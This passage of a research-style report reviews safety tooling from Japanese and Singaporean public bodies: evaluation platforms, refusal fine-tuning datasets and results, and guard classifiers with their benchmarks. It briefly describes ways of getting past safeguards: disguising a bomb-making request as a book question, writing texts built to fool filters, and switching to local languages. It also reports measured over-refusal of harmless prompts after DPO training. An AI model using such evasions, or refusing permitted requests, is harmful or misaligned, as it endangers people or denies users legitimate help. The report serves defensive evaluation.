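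A free tool doesn't solve the budget problem that members described either. It is hard to show a return on money spent on safety, because when the work succeeds, nothing goes wrong. Companies still have to pay staff to write the questions, study the results and fix the problems they find.

The experts suggested that companies would value the tool more if they could use its results as evidence of due diligence, meaning reasonable care. According to the full report, this would depend on future improvements, because the current scores serve a narrower purpose. J-AISI and the task force have not committed to any of the requests, but they plan to turn them into a roadmap, starting in the 2026 financial year.

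### Project Moonshot

Singapore launched Moonshot as an open beta on 31 May 2024, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024). Singapore Law Watch reported that the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that promotes AI testing, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed it. Singapore's safety institute, the Digital Trust Centre, is a separate body.

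Moonshot combines benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. One true-or-false example from the AI Verify Foundation (2024) is the false statement that nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. A model that doesn't know this is false may be a poor choice for a product in Singapore. In red teaming, a person or a program tries to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by presenting a request for bomb-making instructions as a question about a book.

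Moonshot users can build a benchmark from a "recipe", which consists of a dataset, a metric, a grading scale and, if needed, a template for wording the prompts. The grading scale turns a raw score into a grade, which is easier to explain to a manager than a percentage. The company still has to decide which grade is good enough for launch.

Moonshot now has two versions. The original has a web interface and a command line, and produces reports with interactive charts. It was still in beta in February 2026, at version 0.7.6, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot*. Its last recorded update at that point was on 3 February.

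IMDA describes the newer version as generally available, meaning ready for ordinary use. It is made for the automated pipelines in which developers check software before release, so a company can rerun its safety tests whenever it changes the model or the product. The first tests suit question-and-answer applications and cover four risks:

- hallucination, where the model makes things up
- undesirable content
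- disclosure of data
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make the model misbehave

Toxic output, the perspective discussed above, falls mostly under undesirable content. Questions about company procedures are in a separate application, Process Checks, which covers 11 principles of AI governance. This seems better than the Japanese arrangement because good paperwork can't raise the score for a chatbot's answers.

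The foundation owns the original code repository, but the documentation for the newer version lists IMDA as the developer. IMDA also writes the guidance that the tests are based on. Its Starter Kit describes good benchmarks and red teaming, and IMDA says it will add the recommended tests to Moonshot in stages.

In October 2026, IMDA published a second kit, for AI agents, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reported that the kit covers the tools agents use, the data they access and the decisions they make. IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation might eventually meet part of the need the Japanese companies described, since a customer may trust a competent outside tester more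 than a supplier's own chart. Accreditation alone would not determine what score a product needs.

### Testing a product and testing a model

The bank wants to know whether its chatbot, as set up for its customers, is safe enough to launch. It needs different tests from a research evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute, which more often wants to know the most dangerous thing a model can do, or whether a skilled attacker can defeat its safeguards.

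The bank should test the whole product, including its standing instructions, document search and filters. If the model sometimes gives a harmful answer but a filter reliably catches it, customers are protected. A researcher studying the release of an open-weight model, however, needs to know how the model behaves without the filter, and testing with the filter on can hide that.

The users differ too. J-AISI expects the managers responsible for developing or providing a system to run the evaluation, and Moonshot's intended users include compliance teams. These users need ready-made tests and a result they can show to colleagues. Research engineers are usually willing to write code, and they need detailed records and secure environments for running agents. The uses overlap, since Inspect can test a bank's chatbot and Moonshot also provides raw results for closer study.

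The main limitation of the Japanese and Singaporean tools for open-weight models is that they are designed to judge a system by its inputs and outputs. J-AISI's task force listed tests that examine a model's internals among its possible longer-term projects. Neither tool's published description includes rerunning the tests on a fine-tuned copy. That is acceptable in a tool for checking chatbots, but a good score on toxic output doesn't justify releasing a model's weights.

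### Evidence of use

Neither J-AISI nor the AI Verify Foundation appears to have published a count of the companies that use its tool. The best evidence that companies use J-AISI's tool is the task force's trial. About 100 people attended a public meeting about the tool in February 2026, but they may not have gone on to use it.

Moonshot's original repository had 308 stars and 59 forks in February 2026. Inspect had about four times as many stars six months earlier. Moonshot may have fewer partly because its intended users include compliance staff, who are less likely than programmers to bookmark code. DataRobot, an American AI company, is a named partner in Moonshot's development, but this doesn't show that it relies on Moonshot to test products.

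The AI Verify Foundation has also run a pilot in which testers examined applications that were live or about to launch. One aim of the pilot, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, was to identify what Moonshot should focus on next, though participants didn't necessarily use Moonshot. As with Inspect, some companies may be using either tool without saying so.

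## Refusal training from public bodies in Japan and Singapore

A test like J-AISI's can reveal that a chatbot helps with crime, but fixing the problem requires changing the model or putting a filter around it. Public bodies in Japan and Singapore have tried changing the model. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the research institute RIKEN produced AnswerCarefully, a set of 1,800 sensitive questions with suitable answers for developers to use in training. GovTech Singapore trained an existing open-weight model to stop producing abuse in Singlish (Singapore's English creole) and published the result as SEA-LION v2.1 SECURE.

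### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. One AnswerCarefully question asks for the most painful way to kill someone, and its answer points out that murder is a crime and declines to help. For each pair, the training software works out how probable the model makes the given answer, then adjusts the weights to raise that probability. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of giving reply $y$ to prompt $x$, training minimises the average of

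$$-\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

This quantity is about 4.6 when the probability is 1% and 0.7 when it is 50%. With enough examples, the model also starts to refuse similar questions that were not in the training data.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on good answers, while preference optimisation also uses bad ones. In its best-known form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), each prompt comes with two replies, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Such pairs are scarce in smaller languages. Datasets also often contain a good reply to a harmless question but no bad one, and DPO can't use those examples.

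Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each reply. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO first measures how much training has changed the probability of a reply:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

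If training has doubled the probability, $r$ is about 0.69, and if it has halved it, $r$ is about −0.69. KTO then gives the reply a value between 0 and 1:

$$v = \begin{cases} \sigma(\beta(r - z)) & \text{for a good reply} \\ \sigma(\beta(z - r)) & \text{for a bad reply} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the reference point, the average amount the new model has drifted from the old one. The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it rises. Training adjusts the model to increase $v$, which makes good replies more likely and bad replies less likely. The curve flattens at both ends, so a reply far from the reference point changes the model only slightly.

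GovTech's researchers found that KTO training was unstable and suspected that the reference point, $z$, was the cause. Suppose two good replies both have $r = 10$, but $z$ is 5 for one and 10 for the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting they used, the slope of the curve is 0.235 for the first and 0.25 for the second. KTO therefore makes a slightly larger update where the model has already drifted further. Their variant, KTO-S, adds $z$ when $r$ is positive and subtracts it when $r$ is negative, so more drift always means a smaller update. In this example, the slopes become 0.149 and 0.105.

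### What is in AnswerCarefully

The AnswerCarefully safety dataset grew out of efforts to stop a model from answering harmful requests. At the end of 2023, LLM-jp, a consortium that NII hosts to build open Japanese models, had a model that spoke natural Japanese. Sekine (2025) reports in *Building Safety on Japanese LLM* that it listed ten brutal ways to commit murder when its developers asked for them. By February 2024, a version trained on 244 safety examples declined the same request. RIKEN created the first public version of the dataset with help from the testing company Citadel AI and released it that April. NII's centre for large language models (NII-LLMC) expanded it to 1,800 pairs in September.

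The 56 categories in *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) mostly follow Do-Not-Answer, an English dataset. The researchers didn't simply translate that dataset because GPT-4 had generated its questions, which made many of them stilted and meant that OpenAI's terms restricted their use. Human annotators wrote new questions in Japanese instead. They weren't asked for local content, but 27% of the data has some. One question, for example, asks for well-paid *yami-baito*, shady part-time jobs that may involve crime.

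Many of the answers are not plain refusals. For example, the answer to a question about investing 5 million yen lists the usual options and recommends an expert. On contested subjects, the writers tried to present several viewpoints without taking a position. They offer the answers as a starting point for developers to adapt.

Suzuki (2025), in *AnswerCarefully データセット作成*, says the original aim was to collect a wide range of data quickly, using fairly simple questions that an ordinary user might think of. The questions don't include jailbreaks.

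### Does it work?

Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned LLM-jp-13B, a Japanese model with 13 billion parameters, on about 132,000 ordinary examples, with and without the safety data. They set aside 336 of the 1,800 safety pairs for testing, six from each category, and trained on the other 1,464. Because those training pairs made up about 1% of the mix, the researchers also tried repeating them 16 times.

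GPT-4 scored each reply to the test questions from 1 to 5. A 1 or 2 means the reply broke a safety rule, a 3 means it was safe but useless or had some other serious fault, and a 4 or 5 means it was safe and reasonably helpful. The violation rate is the share of replies that scored 1 or 2, and the acceptable-response rate is the share that scored 4 or 5. GPT-4 also rated usefulness by scoring answers to ordinary tasks out of 10, using a Japanese version of the MT-Bench benchmark.

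| Safety data added | Violation rate | Acceptable-response rate | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 43.6% | 3.64 |
| Version 1, once | 35.7% | 53.8% | 3.78 |
| Version 1, 16 times | 21.8% | 63.0% | 3.68 |
| Version 2, once | 27.4% | 59.5% | 3.84 |
| Version 2, 16 times | 15.3% | 71.9% | 3.81 |

With version 2, the number of harmful replies to the 336 questions fell from about 150 to 92, and to 51 with repetition. The share of replies that scored 3 stayed at around 12% to 13%, so the drop didn't come from empty answers.

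The usefulness scores didn't fall either, but they are a weak check for excessive refusal, because ordinary tasks rarely sound alarming. In February 2026 NII published 75 questions that test for it directly. Some use words with an innocent second meaning, such as 大麻, which can mean cannabis or name a railway station in Hokkaido.

GPT-4's marks are better for comparing models than for estimating how safe a model is. With the reference answers, GPT-4's marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of three human raters, about as close as the raters were to each other. Without the answers, the correlation was only 0.51. But GPT-4 can rank replies correctly and still mark them too generously. In the consortium's technical report, *LLM-jp* (2024), human raters found a violation rate of 47.5% in a model trained on 16 copies of version 1, while GPT-4 found 21.8%. The raters used a different and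 much smaller set of 61 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 12.5 points. This probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. Sekine also reports that automatic marking gets the relative order about right but the absolute scores wrong, because it gives more top marks than people do.

The fall from 44.5% to 15.3% is therefore good evidence that the training helped, but the best version's true rate may be well above 15.3%.

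In August 2024 human raters also used the 183 test questions from version 1 to compare 12 models available in Japan, all of them now old. In Sekine's ranking, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B. LLM-jp-13B without safety data came last. The version with 16 copies of that data came eighth, ahead of Meta's Llama 3 8B and two Japanese models built on it. The large differences on such plain questions suggest that many developers had done little safety training in Japanese, but the ranking can't show which models would withstand a determined attacker.

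### Larger models and more training data

In *日本語大規模言語モデルの有用性と安全性の両立に向けたチューニング手法の検証*, Katsumata, Kodama and Miyao (2025) repeated the experiment on LLM-jp-3, the next generation, with about 650,000 ordinary examples. This time a single copy of AnswerCarefully had almost no effect. The 13-billion-parameter model's violation rate was 18.5% without it and 17.5% with it, well within the variation between runs. Sixteen copies reduced the rate to 5.9%, and adding more made little further difference. A developer who adds only one copy of the dataset to a large training mix may therefore see no benefit.

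They also asked every question five times. Without safety data, the model gave at least one harmful reply to 37.8% of the questions. With 16 copies, the figure was 18.2%, about three times the average violation rate, so a user who kept repeating a question would still have received a harmful reply fairly often.

DPO reduced this a lot. The researchers showed a model a few AnswerCarefully questions at a time and had it write new ones in the same categories. Other models supplied safe and harmful replies, and about 68,000 pairs remained after filtering. They also added pairs for usefulness, because training on the safety pairs alone lowered the usefulness score.

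| Model and training | Violation rate | At least one harmful reply in five | Usefulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, 16 copies | 5.9% | 18.2% | 6.20 |
| 13B, 16 copies, then DPO | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.05 |
| 172B, 16 copies | 4.0% | 11.6% | 6.10 |
| 172B, 16 copies, then DPO | 1.7% | 4.8% | 6.36 |

Sekine calls the result for the largest model "almost perfect safety", which seems too strong. GPT-4 again judged the answers, and the new training questions imitated AnswerCarefully's own, so the model had practised the same kinds of question it was tested on. After DPO, the 172-billion-parameter model was still weakest at avoiding leaks of private information. The researchers suggest this is because a model has trouble telling which facts about a person or organisation are already public.

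### SECURE and toxic Singlish

GovTech's project was narrower. SEA-LION is AI Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and version 2.1 builds on Llama 3 8B. The developers had given that version no safety training specific to Singlish, which mixes English with Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects and changes quickly online.

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, took harmless and toxic posts from a Singaporean web forum and Reddit, and wrapped each in an instruction, such as to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. For toxic posts, GPT-4o wrote a refusal as the good reply, and SEA-LION's original reply was the bad one. For harmless posts, they kept SEA-LION's reply as the good one and included no bad one. They trained each version of the model on 25,000 examples, half of them harmless.

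The training needed fairly little computing power because it used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a job like this can fit on a single data-centre GPU.

The researchers tested the models on 12,500 toxic and 12,500 harmless prompts that they had kept out of training. They used LionGuard, GovTech's own Singlish classifier, to judge which replies were toxic.

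| Training | Toxic replies to toxic prompts | Refusals of toxic prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SEA-LION) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| KTO alone | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Supervised, then KTO-S | 8.5% | 99.5% | 4.1% |

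Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. Adding DPO made the model refuse almost a quarter of harmless prompts, because the DPO training data contained only toxic prompts, where refusing was always right. KTO avoided this because its training data also included harmless examples. When the researchers used only the toxic prompts for KTO, the model refused 30.6% of harmless prompts, more than with DPO. KTO-S made training steadier, but the resulting model refused four times as many harmless prompts as the one trained with ordinary KTO.

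Lim and colleagues' best method for reducing Singlish toxicity cut toxic replies from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. Their abstract states a reduction of 99%, which the results don't support. The figure above 99% is the refusal rate.

The refusal and toxicity rates are also hard to reconcile. If the model refused 99.6% of toxic prompts, at least 8.3% of its replies must have counted as both refusals and toxic. LionGuard may have flagged refusals that repeated an insult from the prompt, in which case the 8.7% toxicity rate makes the model look less safe than it was. Alternatively, the researchers counted openings such as "I cannot" as refusals, so some replies may have opened that way and then continued the abuse. Reading a few hundred of these replies would probably show why the two categories overlap.

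Toxic replies also fell from 19.5% to 5.9% on TOXIGEN, a set of machine-written English statements about minority groups, so the effect wasn't limited to Singlish. Neither test covers crime or dangerous advice.

On six general benchmarks, the average score fell by about 3%, which the researchers call negligible. Almost all of the loss came from IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions and where the score fell from 78.7 to 71.5. A company building a customer chatbot would probably notice this drop more than a small change in mathematics scores. Supervised fine-tuning seems to be the cause, since the model trained with only KTO scored 79.9.

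### Publishing the data

Refusal training can reach users through a dataset, a tuned copy of a model, or training that the original developer adopts. Developers can reuse a dataset each time they train a new version, so it can outlast any one model.

The terms of NII-LLMC's *AnswerCarefully Dataset* (2024) permit anyone to use the data to improve the safety of a model's output, in Japanese or other languages, but for no other purpose. They also prohibit redistribution, so unlike Inspect's users, a developer who corrects or extends AnswerCarefully can't republish the whole set. Improvements have to go through NII, which reserves the right to change or withdraw the data without notice.

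NII's own models provide the clearest evidence that AnswerCarefully is in use. The consortium released two versions of LLM-jp-13B trained partly on AnswerCarefully, one with a single copy of the dataset and one with 16 copies. It then used the data to train the LLM-jp-3 "Instruct3" models. The model card for the largest, NII-LLMC's *llm-jp-3-172b-instruct3*, lists AnswerCarefully version 2 among the training data. The card also includes a warning that the models "have not been tuned" for safety, which contradicts the list and is probably left over from an earlier release. The largest model had 1,606 downloads in a month in spring 2025. According to NII-LLMC's *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and Instruct3*, the series has eight sizes, all fine-tuned on the same data, and companies can build on the models of up to 13 billion parameters under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

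There is little public evidence that developers outside the consortium have trained on AnswerCarefully, though some may have done so privately. Even within the consortium, the dataset's role may be changing. The card for LLM-jp's 2026 model *llm jp 4 8b instruct* lists the 336 test questions as a safety benchmark, but this doesn't show that the model was trained on the training questions.

Later versions of the dataset are also meant more for testing than for training. Version 2.2, from May 2025, added English translations and notes on which questions are specific to Japan, to help other countries write their own. The network of safety institutes has distributed part of the set in ten languages. Version 3, released in July 2026, has 300 questions on subjects where views differ between countries. NII-LLMC doesn't intend the answers for training, partly because refusing is often the wrong response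 to such questions. The answers include official Japanese positions where relevant, so training on them would also raise the issue of state influence over what models say.

Other researchers are reusing the questions for tests too. In *A Study on Question-Answer Dataset for LLM Safety Evaluation*, Imamura, Ideuchi and Fujita (2026) analysed AnswerCarefully by hand to develop better questions about illegal activities and better rules for marking the answers. They intend their work for JAI-Trust, a Japanese benchmark project that more than 80 people from various organisations had joined by November 2025.

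### Publishing a tuned copy

Users of SECURE don't have to do the refusal training themselves. They can download the safer SEA-LION under Meta's Llama 3 licence and run it in place of the original, according to GovTech Singapore's *Llama3 8B SEA-Lionv2.1 SECURE*. But they have to know that it exists and choose it over the original. It also becomes outdated when the base model is replaced, because a newer SEA-LION has different weights and would need the training again. AI Singapore's page for the base model, *Llama3 8B CPT SEA-Lionv2.1 Instruct*, already directs visitors to version 3.

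In June 2026, the GovTech Singapore page on Hugging Face listed SECURE with two downloads in the previous month. The model was last updated in February 2025. The download count doesn't measure how many people use the model, since a company that downloaded it in 2025 could still be serving thousands of customers with it. The count also excludes downloads from earlier months, copies that other people have uploaded elsewhere, and developers who have borrowed the training method from the paper.

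The figure does show that almost nobody downloaded this copy from its official page that month. Automated systems, which inflate Inspect's download count, evidently weren't using it either. This is probably because there was little reason to start a new project on an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had replaced. Age alone doesn't explain the low count, since a slightly older GovTech model for spotting off-topic prompts had 833 downloads on the same page.

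### Getting the original developer to adopt it

If the developer includes refusal training in its official release, users get it without looking for it. Models built on that release inherit it, although further fine-tuning can weaken or remove the refusals. NII managed this with LLM-jp-3 because the centre that maintains AnswerCarefully also builds the models. GovTech and AI Singapore are separate organisations, so GovTech would need AI Singapore to add the Singlish data to its own training and repeat the work for each new version.

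There is no clear sign that this has happened. The card for a much later model, *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, still advises users to do their own safety fine-tuning and says the developers did not test the model against adversarial prompts.

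## LionGuard and SEA-Guard, Singapore's public classifiers

A developer who doesn't trust a model to refuse harmful requests can run a guard model alongside it without changing its weights. Two public bodies in Singapore have published guard models. GovTech Singapore makes LionGuard and used an earlier version to judge the replies in its SECURE experiments. AI Singapore released SEA-Guard in February 2026 for eight languages used in Southeast Asia. LionGuard 2 is a tiny classifier that needs a second model to convert text into numbers it can classify, while SEA-Guard is a complete language model that outputs "safe" or "unsafe".

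### How LionGuard 2 scores a text

LionGuard 2 first converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a question about making a bomb should get nearly the same list as its slang version. The main version uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers for each text.

GovTech's own part is a small neural network that turns those numbers into scores. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's seven outputs, or heads. One estimates the probability that the text is unsafe, and each of the other six covers one type of harm.

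| Harm | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Discriminatory remarks | Hate speech |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for minors | Unsuitable for all ages |
| Self-harm | Thoughts of self-harm | Self-harm or suicide attempts |
| Other misconduct | Socially unacceptable | Illegal |
| Insults | No levels | No levels |
| Physical violence | No levels | No levels |

The heads with two levels are ordinal, which means that they treat the levels as steps on a scale. Each produces two probabilities:

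$$p_1 = P(\text{Level 1 or worse}), \quad p_2 = P(\text{Level 2}), \quad 0 \le p_2 \le p_1 \le 1$$

If a comment's hate scores are 0.9 for Level 1 or above and 0.3 for Level 2, the classifier estimates a 30% chance of hate speech (Level 2), a 60% chance of something milder (Level 1) and a 10% chance of neither. A bank could use these scores to block Level 2 messages but only log Level 1 messages.

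The definitions follow Singaporean law and custom. For example, GovTech doesn't treat sexuality as a protected trait, so it labels abuse about someone's sexuality as an insult rather than hate. The overall head should flag it either way, but a foreign company that counts hate speech separately would be using Singapore's definition. Strong swearing about the weather can qualify as Level 1 misconduct, which many companies wouldn't want to block.

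The network has about 850,000 parameters, takes up 3.2 megabytes and trains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. In a pilot, the researchers also fine-tuned LlamaGuard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, which took 16 hours on a data-centre GPU. It did somewhat better on one Singlish test and slightly worse on another.

### What the download leaves out

The LionGuard 2 file that GovTech publishes can't process text by itself. Anyone who runs it needs an OpenAI account and has to send OpenAI every message they want to check. If the bank downloaded an open-weight chatbot to keep its customers' messages in house, using this filter would still send those messages to OpenAI. The filter would also stop working whenever OpenAI's service went down.

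If OpenAI changes or withdraws the embedding model, the classifier will need retraining. GovTech can do this cheaply, but outsiders lack most of the data because GovTech published only about 2,100 of the 26,207 training texts. It withheld the forum comments for privacy and copyright reasons. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers who need reproducible results use a downloadable embedding model, but in their comparison none of these scored above 61.4 on Singlish, against 88.1 for OpenAI's.

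The code on GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard* page shows that the two later variants differ mainly in where their embeddings come from. Version 2.1 uses Google's Gemini embedding service instead of OpenAI's, so it still depends on an outside company. LionGuard 2 lite uses EmbeddingGemma, a Google model of about 300 million parameters that users can download. Lite is therefore the only one of the three that can run entirely on the bank's machines. The scores in the paper are for the OpenAI version, so the bank would need to test lite before relying on it.

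GovTech also limits use of the published LionGuard 2 weights to research and public-interest purposes. Anyone can download the weights, but using them in a commercial chatbot might not be allowed.

### Local training data

The training set contains 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums and Reddit, 2,098 comments that GPT-4o mini rewrote as chatbot requests, and 3,776 texts from English datasets. To label them, the researchers used the three language models, out of six candidates, whose labels were closest to those of six human annotators. They discarded any text on which the three models disagreed.

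The local comments did most of the work. Trained only on them, the classifier averaged an F1 score of 80.3, compared with 45.3 when trained only on the English datasets and 81.5 on both. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

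### Scores by language

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with its predecessor and six other systems on 17 benchmarks: one internal test, three Singaporean benchmarks in four languages each, and four general English ones. The results below are F1 scores on RabakBench, the most varied of the Singaporean benchmarks. The paper's main results table swaps the Chinese and Malay headings, which are corrected here.

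| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| LionGuard 1 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 69.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 69.7 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | n/a | 21.1 | n/a |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 67.0 | 66.2 | 48.7 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 55.2 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 47.3 |
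| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.6 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 73.0 |

On the other two Singaporean benchmarks, which focus on hateful and toxic language, LionGuard 2 scored above 92 in every language except Tamil, where it got 64.5 and 71.5. In general English, it came first on two benchmarks and second on another, but seventh of the eight systems on a set of examples from OpenAI.

Tamil is one of Singapore's four official languages, so the weak results matter for a government filter. The training data contained no Tamil beyond words mixed into Singlish. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments cut the Tamil score on RabakBench from 66.5 to 23.1. The researchers suspect that the translating model toned down the abuse or missed the context. When native speakers wrote 391 new test cases, LionGuard 2 classified only 40.7% of the Tamil ones correctly, compared with 66.7% for a filter that labels every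 text unsafe.

The scores for individual harms are lower than the overall ones. On RabakBench they range from 40.0 for physical violence to 77.2 for milder sexual content. The paper gives no LionGuard 2 score for the more severe level of self-harm, although it gives one for several rivals, so the bank shouldn't assume the classifier can identify the customers who most urgently need help.

### RabakBench

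*Rabak* is a Singaporean word for "extreme". To build the benchmark, described in *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected Singlish forum comments, turned some into chatbot requests, and had language models write more texts designed to fool existing filters. Three language models labelled the resulting 1,341 texts by majority vote, and GPT-4o mini translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language professionals prepared example translations to guide it and checked a sample of the results.

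The benchmark includes phrases that a filter trained on standard English is likely to misclassify. Singaporeans who talk about jumping onto the train track are often just frustrated, but most of the filters flagged the phrase as a serious self-harm risk.

RabakBench favours LionGuard 2 in at least two ways. The same team built both, with the same categories and the same three labelling models, so LionGuard 2 was trained to imitate the models that set the correct answers. The researchers also wrote 293 of the texts to fool five other systems: LionGuard 1, OpenAI Moderation, AWS, Azure and LlamaGuard 3. They didn't target LionGuard 2. Its lead over those five is probably real, given how large it is, but smaller than the table shows.

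The F1 scores are also hard to interpret because 76.6% of the 1,341 texts are unsafe (about 1,027 unsafe and 314 safe). A filter that flagged everything would score about 87, almost as high as LionGuard 2 in Singlish. A classifier that caught 822 of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 17 safe ones (a 5% false-alarm rate) would score 88.1, and so would one that caught 924 and wrongly flagged 147 (a 47% rate). A company choosing a filter therefore can't work out its false-alarm rate from the F1 score alone.

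Newer guard models have narrowed the gap. Chua and colleagues tested 13 systems, though not LionGuard 2, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B did best. It scored 79.0 in Singlish, 82.5 in Chinese, 84.3 in Malay and 83.3 in Tamil. LionGuard 2 is still ahead in Singlish and Chinese but behind in Malay and Tamil, and its average is about two points lower. The case for a local classifier now depends mostly on its performance in Singlish and Chinese and its low running costs.

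*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, also criticizes RabakBench for mostly reflecting how people talk to each other online, because its prompts come from forums. RabakBench rewrites some of the comments as chatbot requests, but this only partly answers the criticism.

### SEA-Guard

SEA-Guard is meant to catch harms that a filter unfamiliar with the local culture may miss. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that assumes all Indonesians are Muslim, which a leading guard model let through. AI Singapore's Mark Pereira told GovInsider (*What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*) that people also get around the safety training of global models by asking in a Southeast Asian language.

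The researchers fine-tuned existing language models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters to classify prompts and replies in Burmese, English, Tagalog, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. SEA-Guard doesn't cover Chinese, so it doesn't replace LionGuard for Singapore. It does run without an outside embedding service, but at two bytes per parameter the largest version takes up about 24 gigabytes, several thousand times as much as LionGuard 2's classifier.

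Language models also wrote the training data. One wrote instructions for a given topic, country and level of harm. Another then wrote prompts as an invented local person, and four models wrote replies. A model scored each text ten times on a five-point scale from safe (0) to harmful (1), and texts that averaged above 0.66 were labelled harmful. For example, four scores of 0.5, four of 0.75 and two of 1 average 0.7, so the text is labelled harmful even though only two of the scores were 1.

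This produced about a million samples per language. The researchers then removed texts that a simple word-counting program could classify with confidence, because a model trained on them might learn to react to certain words and ignore the meaning. About 870,000 per language remained, or seven million in total. AI Singapore's *Model Card for Gemma-SEA-Guard-12B-2602* (2026) lists one million training pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the full set went into the released model.

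Thirty-two native speakers each checked 100 samples and rated about 8% as poor in both writing and labelling. Most of the poor samples were in Burmese, where the generating model sometimes switched to Thai or English. This implies that roughly 30% or more of the Burmese samples were poor, which should worry anyone planning to use SEA-Guard in Myanmar.

Tasawong and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier ranks harmful texts above safe ones across all thresholds. The main test was SEA-SafeguardBench, which Tasawong also led. Its published version, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2026), has 21,640 human-verified samples. The results on its cultural questions, out of 100, were as follows:

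| System | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 12B | 80.0 | 74.3 |
| SEA-Guard 4B | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B (Google) | 78.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 74.6 | 72.8 |
| LionGuard 2 | 65.7 | 44.0 |

LionGuard 2 does badly here partly because several of the languages are new to it. SEA-Guard leads the best competitor by about two points on each task, but its average for prompts combines very different scores. It scored about 99 on the "in-the-wild" prompts, where several other systems also did very well, and only about 60 on requests to generate culturally sensitive content, so the problem it was built for remains mostly unsolved.

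On general safety questions, SEA-Guard 12B beat Qwen3Guard 8B on prompts, by 96.3 to 94.7, and was slightly behind on replies. This is a good result for a model trained only on cultural material. Adding general safety data in early experiments made the model worse at cultural questions.

### One harmful prompt in a thousand

Harmful requests are usually much rarer in a real product than in these benchmarks. Suppose the bank's chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

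| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Let through | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. A classifier with the same error rates would have an F1 score of about 95 on RabakBench but 15 on the bank's traffic.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the bank does when the classifier flags a request. If the chatbot asks the customer to rephrase, stopping 900 harmful requests may justify interrupting one harmless request in a hundred. But if the bank freezes the customer's account, it will usually be punishing someone who did nothing wrong.

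Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few harmful prompts. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 47% of the alarms would be correct. The bank could also send flagged prompts to a second classifier. If that classifier had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would keep 810 of the true alarms and only about 100 of the false ones, so 89% would be correct. In practice, two classifiers will often misclassify the same slang, so the improvement will be smaller.

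These error rates are invented. Neither GovTech nor AI Singapore appears to have published a false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic, so the bank would have to measure its own. It could run the filter for a few weeks without blocking anything and have staff read a sample of flagged and unflagged messages.

### Use and upkeep

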